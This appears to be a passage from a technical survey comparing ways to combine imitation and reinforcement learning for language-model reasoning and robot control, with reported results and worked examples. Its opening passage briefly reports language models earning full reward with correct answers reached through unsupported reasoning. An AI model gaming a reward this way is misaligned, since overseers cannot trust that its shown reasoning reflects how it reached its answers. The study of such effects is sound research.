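The Llama model mastered the eight problems fastest but learned the least from them. A model that memorises the answer to a problem can earn the full reward with almost any reasoning before it. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models often did something like this, reaching correct answers through steps that didn't support them.

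The Llama models gave more varied answers than the Qwen models throughout training, so lack of variety was not the cause. This qualifies the worry that SFT narrows the search, because even sixteen different answers are little use to a learner if none contains a sound argument.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models with 3 billion parameters on two versions of the same examples. One version included the full reasoning, and the other included only the final solution, without the search that led to it. Only the models trained on the full reasoning could then learn from all three kinds of weak supervision.

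Extra training on mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the worked solutions. The finding applies to small Llama models with weak supervision, so it doesn't contradict R1-Zero, which had a far stronger base model and many problems with reliable answers.

### Three ways to combine the same ingredients

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, compared several ways of using the same 8,500 mathematics problems, with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The naive mixture in the last column adds the imitation loss to the reinforcement learning objective at every step, with a fixed weight. The scores are average percentages on five tests:

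| Model | Before | SFT alone | RL alone | SFT, then RL | Naive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.6 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 40.1 |

The naive mixture did worse than reinforcement learning alone for all three models. It also did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning for both Qwen models, but better for Llama. In a comparison of training curves, it had the lowest reward.

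A conflict between the reward and the imitation loss may explain the poor result. If the model has found a short solution that works, the reward makes that solution more likely, while the imitation loss makes it less likely because the example solution is longer. A method by the same researchers that adjusts the examples' influence during training beat all the results in the table.

Using SFT before reinforcement learning gave the best result for Qwen3-8B, but the evidence is weak. Two of the five tests are very small, and solving three more problems on them accounts for 1.8 points of its 2.6-point lead over reinforcement learning alone. The limit on answer length may also have put the models with SFT at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1's solutions are long, and Qwen2.5-3B gave extremely long answers after learning to imitate them, even though it could use only about 4,000 tokens. Adding SFT also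 doubled the total training time, from 6.1 to 12.3 hours.

SFT on worked mathematics solutions could lower a model's scores in other subjects. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 33.0 per cent before training, 32.5 after reinforcement learning alone and 23.9 after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On graduate science questions, the three scores were 32.3, 38.4 and 25.8 per cent.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing an illness. One group of models imitated machine-written reasoning, and the other learned by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Both groups trained on the same tasks with the same answer format, and the researchers then tested them on 11 other tasks.

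For Qwen3-4B, imitation lowered the average score by 0.4 percentage points and GRPO raised it by 5.9. For a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, imitation again lowered the average by 0.4 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.8. Most of that 3.8-point gain came from one task, solving murder mysteries, where the score rose by 30 points. Without that task, the average gain was about 1.1 points.

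This experiment compares imitation with reinforcement learning but doesn't test the effect of their order. Both models had already learned from other models' worked solutions, so it cannot show how well reinforcement learning would have done without that training. It suggests that once a model can reason in the right format, more examples to copy may add little.

### Why the results disagree

Differences between base models explain part of the disagreement, but a model's starting score is a poor measure of whether it needs worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In experiments by Chen, Han and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began with a higher average score than Qwen2.5-3B, yet reinforcement learning alone improved it by only 1.1 points, compared with 17.8 for Qwen. Earlier training data seems to matter more. When Rahman and colleagues gave Llama extra training on mathematical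 text, it behaved much more like Qwen in reinforcement learning.

The quality of the examples matters as well. DeepSeek's worked solutions helped, and most of them came from a model with the same base as the learner. In the picture experiment, a model that couldn't see pictures wrote the solutions, and training on them did harm. Yu and colleagues describe several methods that keep examples close to the learner's own way of writing, for instance by training it on its own correct answers and on corrected versions of its wrong ones. But examples can also be too close. The short ones that Kang and colleagues tested were similar to what the model already wrote, and they prepared it badly for reinforcement learning.

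As SFT continues, its benefits shrink and the model has less and less left to explore during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the next word in an example a probability of 0.9. Raising this to 0.999 reduces the loss by only about 0.1, but it makes all the alternatives together 100 times less likely. A little repetition can still help. With the same amount of computation, Kang and colleagues usually got better results from two passes through half of the examples than from one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues describe newer versions of SFT that leave some probability on the alternatives so that the model has more to explore later.

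Worked solutions are most valuable when the reward is unreliable. Chen, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a checker that gave the wrong verdict at random in 20 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 13.9 per cent, slightly below the untrained model. Their method, which kept using worked solutions throughout training, reached 32.9 per cent. The checker's errors couldn't affect the information in those solutions. The experiment used worked solutions during reinforcement learning, though, and SFT beforehand might protect the model less.

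The kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models still learned mathematics when many answers in the key were wrong. A model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key, so most of its attempts at such a problem get no reward and GRPO makes no update. Random errors in the checker's verdicts are more harmful. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and the checker errs 10 per cent of the time, it has a 57 per cent chance of rewarding at least one of them, and GRPO will then reinforce a wrong answer.

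## Withdrawing human guidance as the agent improves

Training on worked solutions and then switching to reinforcement learning puts all of the guidance at the start. A designer can also withdraw guidance gradually. The timing can follow a fixed schedule or depend on a test of the agent's success, a comparison of returns, or the judgement of a person who is watching.

### Copying less over time

In *probabilistic policy reuse*, the agent follows a teacher's policy with probability ψ at each step and its own policy otherwise, and ψ shrinks on a schedule. If ψ starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent after every run, the agent makes half the choices itself after 69 runs and about 99 per cent of them after 458.

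Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, a method from 2022, has the teacher control the first part of each run and the agent control the rest, so the agent practises in places where success is already close. As the agent improves, the designer shortens the teacher's part until the agent controls the whole run. In the maze with two exits, the agent can't reach the better exit until the last stage, because the teacher makes the first turn and the better exit requires turning the other way.

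An agent keeps what it learned with the adviser after the adviser is withdrawn. In the version of the maze where 30 of the 32 paths end in a fall, an agent that has followed the adviser for a long time has learned that the recommended turnings lead to 6 and that the others nearly always lead to a fall. If it mostly takes the turning that looks best, it will still hardly ever reach the better exit after the advice stops.

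A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to how well the agent is doing. Guidance can fade before the agent can do the task alone, or last so long that the agent spends thousands of runs copying something it has already mastered.

### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, let the agent's own success set the pace. In this Atari game, a character explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and avoiding traps. An agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Their method needs one recording of a person playing:

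1. The agent starts just before the end of the recording and plays on, learning only from the game's score.
2. When at least 20 per cent of its runs match or beat the person's score from that point onwards, the starting point moves back a little.
3. This continues until the agent starts at the beginning of the game and plays without the recording.

To learn to fetch the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of it and only has to jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder that leads to the key, and later still on the far side of a rolling skull.

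Salimans and Chen illustrate the benefit with the example of a walk along a cliff. At each of N steps, one of two actions is safe and the other ends in a fall, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward, which is about a million when N is 20. An agent that starts first from the last step and then from progressively earlier ones needs on the order of N steps to learn each of the N choices, or about 400 in total.

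The trained agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 71,500 in the recording. Much of its play followed the recording, but it picked up more diamonds. It also waited long enough for a key to reappear, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known could happen, and used the key to take a different route. The agent wasn't rewarded for copying the recording, so it could keep this discovery.

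The demonstration was not very good, though. Salimans and Chen were novices who used a tool to rewind the game and undo their mistakes, and expert players score more than ten times as much without such a tool. The agent's skill was also fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the experimenters made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they ran it only once. The method didn't work well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

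They found that in difficult games it was crucial to move the starting point back based on the agent's success, and that a predefined schedule was not good enough. The method also needs a way to restart from any moment in the recording. An Atari emulator can do this easily, but a physical task such as cooking an omelette can't be returned to an earlier state.

### Demonstrations that stay in the training data

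Some methods never remove the demonstrations, and rely on the agent's own experience to outweigh them. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, first trained an agent on human play without letting it act. Part of the training was ordinary reinforcement learning on the recorded rewards. The other part was an imitation loss that requires the estimated value of the demonstrated action to exceed every other estimate by a set margin:

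loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and the margin is 0 for the demonstrated action. If the margin for other actions is 1, and the estimates are 5 for the demonstrated action and 4.5 for the best alternative, the loss is (4.5 + 1) − 5 = 0.5. Without this loss, the estimates for actions that nobody demonstrated could be arbitrarily high, because the data contain no evidence about them.

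The agent then begins to play and trains on a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience. The imitation loss applies only to the demonstrations. The training program picks examples with large prediction errors more often, so the proportion of human data adjusts automatically as the agent learns. The agent's new experience eventually overwrites its old experience, but the program never deletes a demonstration.

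Over the first million steps, the agent outscored the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 of 42 Atari games, and the other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent also beat its best demonstration in 14 of the 42. This is clear evidence that permanent demonstrations don't impose a strict ceiling, but they can still steer the agent towards worse actions. At the first junction in the maze, correct estimates would be 6 for the recommended turning and 10 for the other. With a margin of 1, the imitation loss would be 5, and training to reduce it would push the agent back towards the recommended turning. Whether the agent still takes the better turning depends on how much weight the designer gives each loss.

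### Following the teacher only when it pays

Another approach is to check whether the teacher's choices actually lead to better results. LOLS, an algorithm from 2015, does this one action at a time:

1. The learner acts according to its own policy until it reaches some state.
2. From that state, it tries each possible action and finishes the run each time. Either the teacher or the learner chooses the remaining actions, with chance deciding which.
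3. Training makes the learner prefer the action that led to the best result.

This can produce a learner that outperforms its teacher, because an action that differs from the teacher's choice is judged by its result. But each trial tests only one action. If the learner in the maze takes the first unrecommended turning and the adviser finishes the run, the result is 6, the same as for the recommended turning. The learner discovers the better exit only if it finishes the run itself and happens to take the other four unrecommended turnings as well.

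Teacher Guided RL (2023) compares whole policies. It trains one agent on a combination of reward and imitation, and estimates how well a second agent would do on reward alone. It raises the weight on imitation if the first agent does better, and lowers it otherwise. In the maze, the second agent would soon stumble on the exit worth 10, and the adviser's influence would shrink. ADVISOR would keep imitating, since it checks only whether the learner can predict the teacher. But an agent without a teacher has to explore, and in the version with 30 falls it would fall many times before the comparison was useful.

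### Steering where the agent looks

Guidance can also be limited to exploration. People influence which situations the agent visits, and the agent learns from the results what to do there. In Exploration from Demonstration, a 2016 method, the agent requests demonstrations from people where it is uncertain and uses them to guide its search, but it still learns its final policy from reward. Hester and colleagues cite the method as evidence that demonstrations help in difficult exploration problems.

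Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, developed a version that needs only simple comparisons. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), is for tasks with a known goal, such as stacking blocks in a given arrangement:

1. A person sees two situations that the agent has already reached and says which is closer to the goal.
2. A model trains on these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and learns to estimate the distance from any situation to the goal.
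3. The agent picks a promising situation, returns to it using its current policy, and acts at random from there.
4. The agent trains on its own runs as if each situation it reached had been the goal all along. A robot that aimed for the shelf but put the cup on the table has produced a perfectly good example of putting a cup on a table.

The human answers don't affect the fourth step, so a wrong answer can send the agent to the wrong place but can't teach it a wrong action. The third step also tolerates some wrong answers. The agent picks situations with a probability proportional to e^(−α × estimated distance), where α sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice. If α is 1 and two situations have estimated distances of 1 and 3, the agent starts from the first 88 per cent of the time. If people had got the order wrong, perhaps because the goal looked close but was behind a wall, the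 agent would still start from the right situation in 12 per cent of runs.

Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries to train an agent in a simulated kitchen. They suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took under two minutes. The agent learned better from these people than from a program that judged distances by a simple rule. It also learned better than it did from 1,670 comparisons by four people, although this may be because the larger group made more comparisons.

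In simulation, HuGE outperformed an agent that used the same kind of comparisons as its reward. Very noisy comparisons slowed HuGE's learning but didn't stop it. Both tests used a program instead of people to make the comparisons, and random noise is a mild kind of error. If every person makes the same mistake, as they might with the goal behind the wall, averaging more answers won't remove it.

Torne and colleagues say that the policy still converges on the best solution when the comparisons are wrong or missing. But this could take a long time, because an agent with useless guidance searches almost at random. They also ran HuGE on a real robot, after training it on five demonstrations. The robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 comparisons over 6 hours.

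HuGE protects the agent from bad directions but not from a badly chosen goal. If the adviser in the maze chooses the exit worth 6 as the goal, an agent trained with HuGE will learn to reach that exit reliably. If the agent comes across the other exit, it will have no reason to prefer it.

### Robots with a person at the controls

In robotics, a person can watch the robot and step in when necessary. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms this way. The operator first steers the arm by remote control to collect examples of success and failure. These are used to train a classifier to recognise from camera images when the task is done, and its output serves as the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise.

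During practice, the operator can take over with a three-dimensional mouse at any moment, correct the arm and let go. The program stores these corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. Each update draws half of its data from each store, so the corrections get extra weight. The robot learns from the corrections which actions led to the reward, rather than learning to imitate them, so it isn't trained to copy a clumsy one.

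Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the imitation method was a version of DAgger in which a person also takes over when the robot goes wrong, with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test runs of every task:

| Task | Success with imitation | Time with imitation | Time with HIL-SERL |
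|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average over all tasks | 49.7% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The share of time the operator was in control fell to zero during training, while the imitation method kept needing takeovers. The test runs confirm that the robot could manage alone. The fall in takeovers would not be enough to show this, because the operator could just have become more patient.

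The gain in speed comes from the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start of the run and a success after 100 steps is worth only 0.37, so training favours the quicker one. A policy trained by imitation is not rewarded for speed and reproduces a person's hesitations.

Luo and colleagues tested which kind of guidance mattered in three of the tasks. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard, and every time at flipping an object in a pan. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most in tasks that need continual small adjustments. The researchers didn't use takeovers for the flip, which is over too quickly for anyone to correct.

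They also tested a method that pulls the robot's actions towards the demonstrations throughout training. It averaged 33 per cent on these three tasks, while HIL-SERL without takeovers averaged 49 per cent with the same number of demonstrations. So letting the robot move away from the demonstrations helped, but the takeovers helped more.

Luo and colleagues say HIL-SERL balances human data with the discovery of "novel, superior strategies". Their evidence is strong for superior performance but weaker for novelty. Their maps of the memory card task show that the robot's movements gradually concentrated in a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections. The robot became faster and more reliable at roughly what the operator had shown it. It did learn some recovery behavior that Luo and colleagues attribute to its own practice, such as picking up an object again after someone forced its gripper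 open.

Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task, especially early in training. The situations in which the operator steps in then keep ending in success, so the robot overestimates their value.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) extends the approach by shaping the robot's value estimates around the actions that people chose. Training again begins with 20 demonstrations, followed by practice with human corrections, and the experiments compare the method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm. Its stated aim is to make human takeovers more efficient, which is not the same as helping the robot depart from what the operator would do. Basing value estimates on actions close to the human ones could even make such departures less likely.

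### Showing a solution only when the model fails

A language model's teacher is usually a stored solution or another model, so no human operator is present to notice when the learner no longer needs help. The training program has to detect this from the learner's attempts.

*SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model make several attempts at each problem. If at least one succeeds, the model learns by reinforcement learning alone. If they all fail, it trains instead on a worked solution, which may come from a person or a stronger model. The guidance therefore fades as the model improves, without a schedule. With eight attempts per problem, a model whose attempts each succeed 5 per cent of the time sees the worked solution in 66 per cent of cases. This falls to 6 per cent at a success rate of 30 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent.

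The researchers trained models on five sets of mathematics problems and tested each on seven. SuperRL beat reinforcement learning alone in 24 of the 35 comparisons, did worse in 10 and tied in one. The wins varied widely in size. One was by 0.2 percentage points, while the largest was a gain from 23.6 to 53.5 per cent on LIMO, a set of hard problems, after training on easier ones.

The method did badly when the training problems were hard or unusual. After training on LIMO's 817 problems, SuperRL did worse than reinforcement learning alone on five of the seven tests. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, it scored 18.5 per cent after training on questions of the same kind, compared with 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6 for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues blame LIMO's small size and difficulty. The rule may also contribute, because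 it reserves imitation for the problems that are hardest for the model, whose solutions look least like anything the model would write.

### Weakening the example as the model succeeds

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, adjust the weight of the example instead of switching it on and off. Their method is a form of supervised fine-tuning, but the model trains on its own correct answers as well as on the worked solution. The weight of the worked solution is

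W = W_min + (1 − success rate) × (W_max − W_min)

and each of the model's correct answers has a fixed weight. Suppose W_min is 1, W_max is 3 and a correct answer counts 1. If two of eight attempts succeed, the worked solution has a weight of 2.5 against 2 for the model's own answers, or 56 per cent of the total. If six succeed, it has 1.5 against 6, or 20 per cent. If none succeeds, the model trains on the worked solution alone.

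These are average scores on six mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Best other version of SFT | RASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.7 | 13.5 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.0 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

RASFT performed far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but so did its closest competitors, which also soften the imitation in some way. Its lead over them is substantial only for the smallest model. Fading the example did help that model, whose average fell from 27.7 to 25.5 when Miao and colleagues stopped adjusting the weight to the success rate but kept the rest of the training the same.

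In programming, the Llama model gained the most, scoring 31.6 per cent compared with 24.9 per cent under the best competing method. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programming solutions, so the "expert" was another model. To save computation, Miao and colleagues skip the model's attempts on problems that look very easy or very hard for it and train on the worked solution alone, so an easy problem can get full guidance even though the model needs little help with it.

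### Partial solutions

A worked solution can also serve as a starting point, as the recording did in Montezuma's Revenge. This is much easier with text than with a robot, because a program can paste any part of a solution after the question and let the model continue. R³, a method from 2024, starts the model near the end of a worked solution, with only a step or two left to find, and then moves the starting point back toward the question.

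Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, give the model part of a solution written by DeepSeek-R1 and ask for the next step. The model first reasons in its own words and then writes the step, and only the step is scored. The reward is twice the number of characters that match DeepSeek-R1's step, divided by the total length of the two steps. If DeepSeek-R1's step has 40 characters, the model's has 60 and 35 of them match, the reward is 70/100, or 0.7.

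Deng and colleagues' method gives the model something to learn from even when it can't solve the whole problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 hard problems. Imitating the full solutions made the model worse, and RLVR alone improved it slightly. Their method did better than either, and using it first and then switching to RLVR gave the best results.

The final switch to RLVR is important for exploration because, until then, a correct step that differs from DeepSeek-R1's earns little reward. After the switch, an unusual route to the right answer earns as much as the expected one, provided the model still tries it.

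A weaker model can guide a stronger one. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two small models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, write the beginnings of solutions for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The larger models continued from one of these openings in 20 per cent of their training problems and started from scratch in the rest. Because another model had written the opening, the larger models were less certain how to continue and tried more varied continuations.

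Some openings were misleading, and the model earned less reward during training than with ordinary GRPO. Afterwards, without openings, it did better than the GRPO-trained model in most tests, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. When the openings came from the 1-billion-parameter model, the success rate on the first attempt stayed about the same, but the success rate over 128 attempts improved. A weak teacher has little knowledge to pass on, so this result suggests that guidance can help just by leading a model to try approaches it wouldn't have tried on its own.

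### Learning to do without hints

A model that practises with hints may come to depend on them. In the experiment with short hints such as "Pythagorean theorem", Lee and colleagues had to make sure that the model could later solve problems without hints. They found that leaving the hint out of about half of the attempts worked best. They also added a second training objective, which takes good answers the model found with a hint and raises their probability when the same question is given without the hint.

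Their method can also give extra credit for success with a hint that rarely works. Suppose four attempts use one hint and three succeed, while four use another and one succeeds. GRPO gives all four successes the same credit, which is 0.5 before rescaling. Lee and colleagues split the credit into two parts and multiply the second by λ:

credit = (reward − average for this hint) + λ × (average for this hint − overall average)

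With λ at 0.5, a success with the reliable hint earns 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the single success with the other hint earns 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The paper proves that a correct answer still gets more credit than a wrong one whenever λ is above 0 and at most 2.

With eight attempts per problem, GRPO averaged 45.4 per cent and the method averaged 3.5 percentage points more. On one problem, the method made the model much more likely to use the shoelace formula, which gives the area of a polygon from the coordinates of its corners. GRPO had sampled that approach only once. GPT-4o mini generated the hints before training began, so they couldn't adapt to the learner's progress. Lee and colleagues note that a fixed set of hints may become less useful over time.

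### Rewarding departures from the teacher

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, go further and use the teacher as an example of what not to copy. The teacher is the same model as the learner, but can also see a correct solution. Other methods train the learner to agree with the teacher. Kim and colleagues accept that this is useful after a failure, but argue that after a success it replaces the learner's own working reasoning with the teacher's.

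Their method applies ordinary GRPO to wrong answers but adjusts the credit each token gets in correct ones. For each token, it divides the learner's probability by the teacher's. A ratio above 1 means the learner was more likely than the teacher to choose that token, so the token gets extra credit. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the ratio is 2, but the method limits the effect. With a cap of 1.2 and the adjustment at half strength, the token gets 10 per cent more credit.

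Tokens such as "wait", "another" and "consider" set the learner apart, while the teacher favoured words such as "conclude" and "final". This looks like the imitation gap again, since a teacher that has access to the solution does not need to look for a different approach.

The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems, first for a single attempt and then for 16 attempts:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
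|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% / 47.7% | 27.7% / 50.3% |
| GRPO | 31.7% / 53.2% | 35.2% / 55.4% |
| Extra credit for agreeing with the teacher | 28.8% / 50.2% | 33.2% / 52.9% |
| Extra credit for departing from the teacher | 37.4% / 58.2% | 39.4% / 65.5% |

Agreeing with the teacher worked worse than having no teacher, and departing from it worked best. The gain at 16 attempts suggests the models did more than produce their usual solutions more reliably. But a departure from the teacher isn't necessarily a new strategy, since a model can write "wait" and then continue with the same method. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show whether the untrained models could already solve the extra problems occasionally.
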